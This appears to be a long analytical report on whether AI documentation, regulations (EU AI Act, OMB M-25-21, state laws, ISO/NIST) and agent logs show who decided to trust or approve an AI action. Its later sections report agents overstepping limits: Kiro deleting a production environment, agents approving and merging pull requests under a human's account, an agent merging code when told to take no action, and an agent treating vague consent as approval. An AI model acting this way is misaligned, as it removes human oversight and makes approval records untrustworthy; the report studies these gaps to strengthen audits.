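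OpenAI did not intend to publish a model card for GPT-4.1, while Google's card was delayed. On launch day, a user looking for either card would have found nothing. Both companies' explanations became public because a reporter asked.

### Cards that language models write

Blanks are also becoming less informative because language models can now fill them. Toma and colleagues built two tools for this. The first rearranges an existing card under the headings of the 2018 template. They instructed it to add nothing and to write "Not available" where the original had no information, but it still added unsupported text or misread the original in 147 of 1,440 sections, about 10%.

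The errors were most common in the sections on ethical considerations and intended users, each of which had problems in 15 of the 48 cards. The tool tended to list "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" as users when the original card had named few of them or none. It copied the template's description of the ethics section into about ten cards. For one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that the developer had never documented.

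Toma and colleagues consider these errors low-risk because they are vague, seldom false on technical matters and easy to correct. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to download. But the empty section was useful evidence for anyone trying to find out whether the developer ever thought about ethics, and the tool replaced it with a paragraph that makes it look as if the developer had.

The tool also sometimes invented the developers' reasons for choosing their data, which the template requires, by inferring a motive from the model's size or architecture. The inquiry into the Ariane failure could assess the decision about the simulations because the engineers' reasons were still available. An investigator might mistake a machine-written motive for the same kind of evidence, even though no engineer ever had that motive.

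The second tool writes a new card from a model's files and any associated paper. Its cards had fewer blanks than the human-written originals in 13 kinds of section and more in 16. For example, seven of its cards had no information on how developers prepared the training data, compared with 20 of the originals. Some of the reduction is a real improvement, because developers often describe in a paper what they omit from the card. But in Toma and colleagues' results table, every drop in the number of blanks counts as an improvement, whether the new text reports a fact or a guess. A panel of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, but one of the two main judges was the model that had written the cards, which makes the result weaker evidence of their accuracy.

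In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which ten language models wrote cards from research papers. They measured completeness as the share of the fields filled in a reference card that the model also filled, so a program that wrote something in every field would get a perfect score. Separate ratings for faithfulness and accuracy penalise invented text, but language models also wrote the reference cards, using more sources. The highest-rated model filled 79% of the fields in the reference model cards. On average, the models filled fewer than half of the fields on abstract topics such as ethics, where the sources contained little information.

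Zhang and colleagues recommend treating machine-written cards as drafts for people to check. The checking will help most if the tool visibly marks each place where its sources lack information and lets only the developer replace the mark. Otherwise the reviewer has to notice that nothing supports a fluent paragraph on ethics, which is harder than noticing an empty box.

### Why developers leave things out

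Developers have legitimate reasons for not publishing everything. Mamirov and colleagues list the cost of safety evaluations and record-keeping, and the risk of revealing training methods, data sources or design choices to competitors. Disclosure can also weaken security. Wan and colleagues ask companies how they prevent the theft of their models, and a full answer would help someone trying to steal one. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same.

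Limited time and money are a better reason for skipping tests than for leaving part of a model card blank. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. That didn't include any new safety tests, which can be expensive, but someone who knows that a model wasn't tested can write "not tested" in a few seconds.

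Secrecy can justify withholding information, but it seldom justifies hiding the fact that something was withheld. The toxicity card from 2018 used one word to withhold its dataset, which revealed nothing because everyone knows that such a model has training data. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier proposal for a field where developers would declare known problems that they can't or won't fix. The field would record the decision without explaining how to exploit the problem.

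There are exceptions. An attacker who reads "Tested for help with nerve agents, result withheld" could infer that the model is worth trying. A developer in that position could show the result to a government or an outside evaluator and publish only that it had done so.

A bigger obstacle is that admitting a test was skipped usually looks worse than leaving the section blank. A journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can quote "we considered this test and did not run it" but has nothing to quote from an empty section. Similarly, a regulator could have used a written refusal to encrypt laptops against the Dallas hospital. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of their index, and suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a very good one. On many of the topics that companies disclose least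 about, the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

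## Which deployment records must state a decision?

Developers have little commercial reason to admit which questions they skipped, so lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to require some of the answers in writing. Nearly all of these rules require documents. Fewer require a person with authority to state that they decided to rely on a system, and fewer still require an entry when someone decides to leave out a safeguard. Entries of this last kind matter most for finding unexamined defaults, because without them a reader can't tell whether people rejected a missing safeguard or overlooked it.

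### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's AI Act applies many of its heaviest duties only to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until those dates, nobody has to keep the high-risk records described here.

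A system on the Annex III list counts as high-risk unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, concludes otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the grounds. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
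- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that considers its system exempt must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

This is a written decision not to apply safeguards, much like the one a hospital writes when it declines encryption under US health privacy rules. But Article 6 doesn't specify who at the company must reach the conclusion or require anyone to sign it, so an unsigned memo by a junior engineer might be enough.

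The public will also see less of the decision than legislators first planned. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the database entry for an exempt system gives the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition that the provider relied on. Statewatch's *Annex II* has the earlier wording, which also required "a short summary of the grounds" and a list of the countries where the system was on sale. The 2026 amendment deleted both requirements. The European Union presents this as a simplification that preserves the protection, since authorities can still request the full assessment. The change seems to save providers little work, because one that has already written the assessment could summarise it in a few minutes. Some summaries would have been boilerplate, but critics could have disputed even a boilerplate reason. An entry such as "narrow procedural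 task" is only a code and, like the codes in a hospital record, doesn't show how carefully anyone chose it.

Article 6's documentation duty also does not cover providers that never ask whether their system is high-risk. It falls on a provider "who considers" its listed system not to be high-risk. A start-up that has never heard of Annex III will not register its product, and a database search will return nothing, just as it would for a product outside the list. A national authority is still better placed than New York's regulator, because it can often tell from a product's purpose that the product is on the list. If the provider then has neither an assessment nor the high-risk paperwork, it has broken the law, whether or not it considered the question.

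Systems already on the market may stay outside the Act for years. A high-risk system that its provider lawfully put on the market before the new dates falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider can go on selling further units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Heavier use of an old system would apparently not bring it under the Act, although heavier use was part of the reason the Nimrod's 30-year safety record was a poor guide.

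### Residual risk, logs and overseers

Of the duties for high-risk systems, those in the European Commission's *Article 9* come closest to requiring a trust decision. Providers must document a process for managing risk and keep working on the risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges this. Someone must sign the declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider files a copy in the EU database, so investigators can identify the signer. But the signer vouches for compliance with the law and does not have to explain in the declaration why the remaining risk was worth taking.

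Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically. The provision, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 12*, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or change substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and letting the organisations that use it monitor how it runs. None of these involves recording why anyone chose to rely on the system. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim such as "a person approves every external email", a gap that draft standards for agent logs only partly fill.

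*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it and to decide "in any particular situation, not to use" it. But an overseer who accepts an output doesn't have to write anything down, whether or not they considered refusing it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. The article does not require deployers to record why they chose a system or whether they considered doing without one. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better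 evidence would name a reviewer and state that person's authority to decide and the events that should make them step in.

Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months may be long enough to trace a fault but is very short for reconstructing a decision. The papers that showed what RAF officials had considered before the Nimrod fire were eight years old when the aircraft was lost.

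Article 26 is much stricter when police run a biometric search for a particular suspect through footage they already hold. Except for some initial identifications, they need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data, and they must document every use in the case file. So the drafters knew how to require a decision by an identifiable authority that could refuse. They seem to have thought this too burdensome for ordinary uses, and they were probably right about most of them.

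### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show they follow these rules. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires developers to decide explicitly whether a model's risks are acceptable. The developer sets criteria for acceptable large-scale risk, assesses the model against them, and decides whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using it. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must justify its conclusion, explain how it made the decision, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

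This is the nearest thing to a full decision record in the EU's rules. PocketOS had no such note of conditions for its token.

The Code covers only a developer's decision about its own model, so it does not address whether a bank or a hospital deliberately chose to rely on that model. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public may get a summary at most. Developers can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. The 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", although a developer can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

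### US federal agencies: written exemptions and signed risks

US federal agencies must already follow a more demanding rule about their own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' operations, issued memorandum M-25-21, which is reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Memo 25-21* (2025). The memo sets minimum safeguards for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that have legal or other significant effects on things such as people's rights, safety or access to services. It lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, criminal risk assessment and the hiring of federal staff.

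An official who concludes that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the Chief AI Officer can reverse the conclusion at any time. To waive a safeguard for a high-impact use, the Chief AI Officer must determine in writing, from an assessment of the particular system, that the safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate this responsibility, must recertify each waiver every year, and must send OMB its scope, justification and evidence within 30 days.

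Agencies must then publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with the reason for it. An agency that has none must publicly say so. This is strong negation in practice, since the agency has to state "no active waivers" and a blank means it hasn't complied. Agencies that use no AI and don't expect to use any must also put that in writing.

For high-impact uses, an agency must complete an impact assessment before deployment. The assessment compares the AI's expected benefit with the agency's existing process and covers the effects of using the AI and of not using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and their comments go to the person who will accept the risk, who must then sign. If everyone does this honestly, the file will contain a residual risk acceptance with a name, a purpose, evidence, any objections, and the alternative of not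 using the AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the impact assessments and the waiver process carry over from the Biden administration's memo, so two administrations with very different views of AI regulation have included them.

The memo still allows unexamined defaults. It requires the written notice only for the 15 categories, so an official who never asks whether a use outside them is high-impact doesn't have to write anything. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must list its AI uses at least once a year, but that list depends on staff reporting what they use. The memo does not require a coverage record to test whether the list is complete.

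Chief AI Officers are also an awkward choice to grant waivers and receive the notices that a use is not high-impact, because the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". An advocate can still turn down a bad waiver, but it would be easier to believe that an exemption had received real scrutiny if its reviewer had no stake in adoption. Agencies must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the safeguards, but this may not be enforced. The Office of Personnel Management kept its systems running without valid authorisations under a rule that looked just as firm.

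### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also publish a summary of those assessments with each new frontier model. Outsiders can therefore read how a company is supposed to decide and some of the evidence it had, but the company doesn't have to name who decided.

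Two smaller provisions in the California law deal with gaps more directly. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it removes sensitive material from a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The law thus requires developers to label and explain the gaps left by information they withhold. It has no equivalent requirement for questions that nobody at the company asked, and such a requirement would be much harder to enforce.

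New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027 and require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Unlike a reader of the published documents, an auditor with access to internal files could check whether a review described in the framework took place.

### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In its guidance on measurement, NIST recommends that organisations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. Recording which of the two applied would distinguish a choice not to measure a risk from an inability to measure it, two of the possible reasons for a blank in a model card. NIST also recommends an explicit decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. The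 framework is voluntary, so no regulator enforces these recommendations under it.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has more force because companies can seek certification against it. Its annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as impact assessment and event logs. A company must review them and produce a *statement of applicability*, which gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. Designated managers must also approve the remaining risks. Because the list of controls is fixed, a certification auditor can spot the fault if a company excludes a control without giving a reason.

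A company can justify every control it excludes and still have staff relying on an AI tool that no manager has considered, because the justifications cover controls rather than uses of AI. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and customers may see the certificate but not the statement containing the justifications.

### A hiring tool that its maker considers low-risk

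A hypothetical vendor sells recruiters a program that copies qualifications, job titles and dates from CVs into a table, without scoring or ranking anyone. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but the vendor concludes that copying data is a narrow procedural task and releases the program in January 2028.

The vendor may or may not be right. Article 6 gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, but they were still in draft that July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert on the amendments from the law firm Paul, Weiss. *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a summary from the law firm Gowling WLG, warns that providers cannot rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions to avoid the high-risk label. If the program predicted which applicants would perform well, it would almost certainly be profiling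 them, and the exemption would not apply.

Under the AI Act, the vendor has an assessment in its own files, and the EU database has an entry citing a "narrow procedural task" or similar wording. The employer that buys the program has no such record, because the duties in Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Suppose a recruiter begins sorting the table by years of experience and reading only the top 20 CVs. The employer now relies on the program to help select people, and may be rejecting good applicants whose dates the program misread. The Act does not require the employer to record whether anyone considered this, and the vendor's decision that its product was low-risk removed the employer's main reason under the Act to consider it.

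A US federal agency buying the same program would have to consider how it uses the program itself. OMB presumes that screening job applicants is high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. An official who thought the table was only a convenience would have to make that case in writing to the Chief AI Officer, and the agency would publish a summary with the reason. The official might still be wrong, or might not know about the sorting, but a reporter or a rejected applicant would have a dated statement to compare with what recruiters do.

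The other regimes would add little. Under the state frontier laws and the Code of Practice, there would be no file on the program itself. If the vendor had built the program on a large developer's model, there might be a report on whether that model could help someone make a weapon, but it wouldn't help anyone judge how the program reads CVs. A vendor following NIST's framework would note that it had not measured how often the program misreads foreign qualifications, and might add the reason. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor's statement of applicability would explain any excluded controls but wouldn't have to mention this program.

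The federal memo works best in this example because the organisation that relies on the program has to answer the question. Under the AI Act, the vendor has to answer it, but the vendor can't see how recruiters will use the table. The last column of the table below shows what the answer would be under each rule if nobody with authority had ever considered the matter.

| Rule | Written decision, including one not to act? | Who signs or approves | Who can read it | Would it expose an unexamined default? |
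|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 6(4), from December 2027 | Yes, if a provider considers a listed system not high-risk | Not specified | Authorities on request; the public sees only the condition | Only if an authority finds the system |
| EU Article 9, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes for remaining risk | Not specified, though someone signs the declaration of conformity | Mainly authorities | Partly, at the provider |
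| EU Article 12, same dates | No, only events | Nobody | Provider, deployer and authorities | No |
| EU Articles 14 and 26, same dates | No, except for police biometric searches | A judge or similar authority, for those searches | Authorities | No, except for those searches |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes, on whether to proceed with a model | The developer | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Yes, for models whose developers signed |
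| OMB M-25-21, in force | Yes, for exemptions, waivers and accepted risks | An agency official, the Chief AI Officer or the person accepting the risk | OMB; the public sees summaries of exemptions and waivers | Yes, for high-impact uses that the agency has listed |
| State frontier laws, from 2026 or 2027 | Partly, through a published process | Not specified | The public, apart from removed material | Partly, for model releases |
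| NIST framework, voluntary | Recommended, including for unmeasured risks | The organisation chooses | The organisation | Only if the organisation follows it |
| ISO/IEC 42001, voluntary | Yes, for excluded controls | Designated managers approve remaining risks | Certification auditors | For controls, but not for each use of AI |

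## Can an agent's log show who decided to allow an action?

An agent's log often exists even when nobody has kept a deployment record, so investigators are likely to look there first. The EU's logging rule will require high-risk systems to record events but not decisions, so what a log can show about a decision depends mostly on the vendor's design.

### From a permission setting to an effect

An agent's action can leave traces at five points: the permission setting, the agent's request, the approval, the execution and the effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents the fields of each log entry. Suppose the agent proposes a command that would delete old files from a company's online storage.

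| Step | Typical entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A change of permission mode, with the old mode, the new one and the trigger | The mode changed during the session | Who chose the mode in which the session started |
| Request | The name of the tool and an identifier for the call | The agent proposed to use that tool | The exact command, unless someone turned on detailed logging |
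| Approval | "Accept" or "reject", with a source | The software let the call through or stopped it | Often, whether a person considered it |
| Execution | Success or failure, and the time taken | The tool ran | What changed outside the session |
| Effect | An entry in the storage provider's own log | Someone or something deleted the files through a certain account | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |

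The identifier links a decision to its result, so an investigator can follow one call through the log. But by default the log omits the text of the command, so an accepted deletion looks the same as an accepted request to list files. Both appear only as accepted uses of the command line. The entry for the result also contains the word "accept", but this adds no information because the software writes that entry only for calls it has let through.

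The name on a log entry can also be misleading. When colleagues use Claude from a shared chat channel, it works under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take this action for this person. A valid login or token, such as the one in the PocketOS deletion, proves only who is making the request.

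### Where the permission came from

An agent's action may be allowed for at least five reasons. The vendor may have shipped the software with a permissive default. An administrator may have set a policy for the whole organisation. The user may have chosen a mode or written a rule, given a *standing permission* (an approval that covers later actions without a new request), or approved this one action.

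These differ in how likely it is that someone made a trust decision. A vendor's default, like Railway's broad token, is not a decision by the customer. An administrator can decide for the organisation, but can also copy a settings file without reading it. Claude Code's log mostly merges these sources:

| Source of the permission | Who could have made a trust decision | Label in the log of an interactive session |
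|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default mode | Nobody, unless the customer reviewed the default | `config` |
| Administrator's policy | The administrator | `config` |
| User's own mode or rule | The user | `config` |
| Standing permission from an earlier prompt | The user, at that prompt | `user_permanent` or `user_temporary` once, then `config` |
| Single approval | The user | `user_temporary` |

According to Anthropic's documentation, a `config` entry doesn't indicate which of its possible sources matched. The label also covers tools that the software treats as inherently safe. `user_temporary` can mean either a single approval or permission to read or edit files for the rest of the session. When another program runs Claude Code, calls that match a saved rule keep the label `user_permanent`, so the label could refer to a click made a second earlier or months earlier.

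According to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex similarly logs whether each decision came from configuration or the user. It also logs the approval policy at the start of each session, which shows what policy was in force but not whether anyone chose it.

An investigator can sometimes work out who chose the permission mode recorded in a log. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, a new terminal session takes its mode from the command that started it, then from a settings file, and otherwise from the built-in default. If neither the command nor a settings file specified a mode, the vendor chose it. But checking this requires the settings files as they were that day, and a setting in a project's shared file may have been a colleague's choice rather than the user's.

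### When Anthropic changed the default

A change of default shows how much can depend on whether someone saved a setting. Claude Code used to start in manual mode, in which it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. In this mode a second AI model reviews actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. What happened next depended on the user's settings:

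- Users who had never set a default mode got a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode.
- Users who had set a different default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch.
- Users whose administrator had set a default saw no change.

Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy rules.

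Anthropic in effect treated a saved setting as a choice and a missing one as no choice. Software has little other evidence to use, but this rule misclassifies some people. A user who compared the modes in July, preferred manual mode and found it already on had no reason to save anything. Their adopted default left no record, so the August update treated them like someone who had never opened the settings. A colleague who had explicitly saved manual mode kept it. Until August, the two would have had the same prompts and the same kind of log, just as AWS's implicit and explicit denials look alike until the rules change.

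The one-time question produces better evidence of a choice than the notice, because the user has to answer it. But a user who declines keeps the old setting, so the settings file looks the same whether the user declined auto mode or never saw the question.

A saved rule is also weaker evidence of a decision than it seems. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything. These figures all appear, from the arithmetic, to be shares of active users. If so, fewer than 2% had written only narrower rules.

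Someone who adds a rule allowing Python so that a test script runs without prompts has made a choice, but may not have considered what else the rule permits. Crane similarly chose his token for one purpose, but it covered many. Claude Code ignores rules this broad while auto mode is on and applies them again when the user leaves that mode, so an investigator who finds such a rule also needs to know which mode the session was in.

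Standing permissions were common in other forms too. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anthropic published these figures to argue for its new default, arguing in part that people approve prompts out of habit. A large share of agents' actions are therefore probably logged with the uninformative label `config`.

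### Who gave Kiro its access?

The dispute over Amazon's coding agent Kiro and the 13-hour interruption in December 2025 was partly about inherited access. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed the engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions and said that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default.

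Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. They also said that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

These accounts are compatible. Kiro apparently inherited its access from the engineer's role, so an investigator would need to find out whether anyone chose the role's permissions and whether anyone at Amazon decided that agents should have all the access their operators have. The company may instead have carried that practice over from older tools without considering it. The role's edit history, any policy on agents' access, and Kiro's log of what allowed the deletion could settle much of this.

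Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem and publicly announced that it now requires peer review for production access. The new rule is a decision about future access, but it gives little evidence of whether anyone had considered the old access.

Edits to internal documents can also remove evidence of what people considered. Before a meeting about later outages, an Amazon document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to Fortune (2026), which drew on reports by CNBC and the Financial Times. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it, so the deletion may have been a correction. Someone who read only the final version would not know that an earlier one had cited AI-assisted changes.

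### Two-person approval at Bashi AI

Peer review leaves useful evidence only if the record of an approval identifies a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined whether approval records did so at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit analysis software. Manji, the firm's technical lead, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which the company would have to show that it controls changes to its product.

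Bashi's three-person engineering team keeps its code on GitHub. A developer proposes a change as a *pull request*, someone reviews it, and someone merges it into the main branch, the shared version of the code. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and worked through Manji's.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions. Explicit markers or the account that opened the request linked 657 of the 786 pull requests to agents.

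From 3 October, GitHub consistently enforced a two-person rule on the main branch. Every merge needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Manji recalculated from the platform's records whether each merge had met the rule. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges had.

In 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it for one of the other engineers, so agents had both worked on the change and approved it, though the approval looked like a check by a second person.

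The transcripts show that an agent submitted these approvals, and GitHub's records show which account it used, when, and for which version of the code. Neither source shows who decided to accept the change. Manji had made the decision for some of the approvals that agents submitted on Manji's behalf. Manji left other decisions to agents, with instructions to review the change critically, and kept no record of which were which. Nobody can now sort the 71 approvals into human decisions and delegated ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that no person decided any of them.

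The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but those approvals don't prove that a person decided to allow the merge either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer reported using agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checking the agents' findings and deciding what to post.

Even the finding about the 71 depended on transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days, so Manji had none from before 14 September. The matching of transcripts to GitHub events seems sound, since a hand check of 30 random matches found only one error.

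Entries for merges had similar weaknesses. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, so a merge does not prove that anyone asked for it. In October, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds on working branches that the rule did not cover, and GitHub attributes all seven to the technical lead. The team's change log listed four merges on 1 October as having passed their tests, but GitHub's records showed a failed test for three and no test before the merge for the fourth.

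The records also lost the conditions people attached to their approvals. On 16 October, just after the study's cut-off, an engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub stored both as ordinary approvals, and the technical lead's account merged both without the fix. The engineer had made a real decision with a stated limit, but the two-person rule counted it as unconditional approval.

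This is a study of one firm by its own technical lead, and the rule had been consistently in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence. These are good reasons not to apply the 27% to other companies, but they matter less for the main point, because any account that both a person and an agent can use will have the same ambiguity.

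Better transcripts would have helped Manji, but a conversation with an agent can be ambiguous too. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied logs from seven of their own projects, in which Claude Code needed their approval before each stage of work. During the revision of a book, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. They answered by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent treated this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to an already approved list. A second agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the work went ahead. Abdo and Brom later ordered the agent to reverse it. Someone who read only the task list would have seen the four tasks in an approved file and could have assumed that they were approved too.

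In another of the projects, Abdo and Brom told the agent to continue without asking at each step, and this standing permission later covered a new interruption. The agent's entries about one correction are also inconsistent, since two cite a request or authorisation from them and a third cites neither.

### A logged confirmation and a grant

If an agent writes the record of its own approvals, an auditor needs another record to compare it with. Zhao works out which records would be needed to check a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". The firm first has to specify four things:

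- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

It must do this before anyone reaches a verdict. Vague claims such as "our agent is safe" fail at this stage.

Zhao's example, invented for teaching, covers emails with attachments that an agent sent outside a firm in March 2026. The policy requires each email to fall within a *grant*, a permission that an authorisation server issues for stated actions. The grant must name the recipient and include a fingerprint of the attached file, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The agent, the authorisation server and the firm's mail gateway each keep a separate log.

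There are three possible verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one email broke the policy. It is *supported* if they show that they captured every email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao applies these verdicts to five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
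| A | Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not show which emails went out |
| B | An approved grant at 10:02:11 and a delivery at 10:02:15, with recipient and file matching in all three logs | This email complied, but the claim also depends on the others |
| C | A confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no matching grant in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
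| D | An agent log entry that names no grant, and a server log lost during a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email, since a person may have used the same account |

In states B and C, somebody seems to have agreed to the email, but the evidence differs. The confirmation in state C comes from the agent's own interface and shows only that the interface registered a click under someone's account. The grant in state B comes from a server the agent does not control, and an auditor can compare the recipient and file in the grant with what the gateway delivered. If a person had approved an email to the firm's lawyer but the agent had sent the file to a journalist, the grant would not match the delivery.

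Zhao takes this distinction from a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force. According to the draft, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and developers must tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. An earlier version, *AI-Auth* (2026), also requires audit trails to record the user or system on whose behalf an agent acts. The draft mostly combines existing standards, as IDPro's *Assembly Required* explains, so companies may already have many of the parts. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Zhao also notes that its minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing what a person had approved.

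Contradicting a claim like this takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the server's log is complete, one email without a grant contradicts the claim. Supporting it is harder because the agent's log may omit emails. Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both with grants. Now suppose it also sends a third without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both cases, but the claim is true only in the first, so an auditor who has only that log can't conclude that the claim is true.

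A digital signature protects the entries in the log but cannot reveal one the agent never wrote. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The auditor needs a coverage record such as the mail gateway's log.

Zhao's proofs assume that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's owner, but this assumption fails at Bashi. The approvals there resembled grants in that GitHub kept its records independently of the agents and each approval named the exact version of the code. An auditor could support the claim that a second account approved every merge from 3 October, but whether a second person did so would be undecidable, because agents could use the technical lead's account. A grant has the same weakness unless the agent cannot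 approve it. Zhao concedes that even a sound grant does not show what the approver understood.

### When the action does not match the decision

A log can record a person's decision accurately while the software does something else. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, looked for such mismatches in public workflows for n8n, a program that links apps and AI models into automated sequences. They selected 100 workflows that seemed to have a clear approval step and ran each one twice with the same content, answering Approve once and Reject once. They intercepted the outgoing requests so that the runs had no real-world effects.

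Of the 100 workflows, 59 produced comparable pairs of runs. A rejection stopped the action in 55 of these but not in the other four. Three of the four never checked the person's answer. One sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production, and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its branch for rejections and then set the status to "Approved". All four passed a check for whether an approval step was present.

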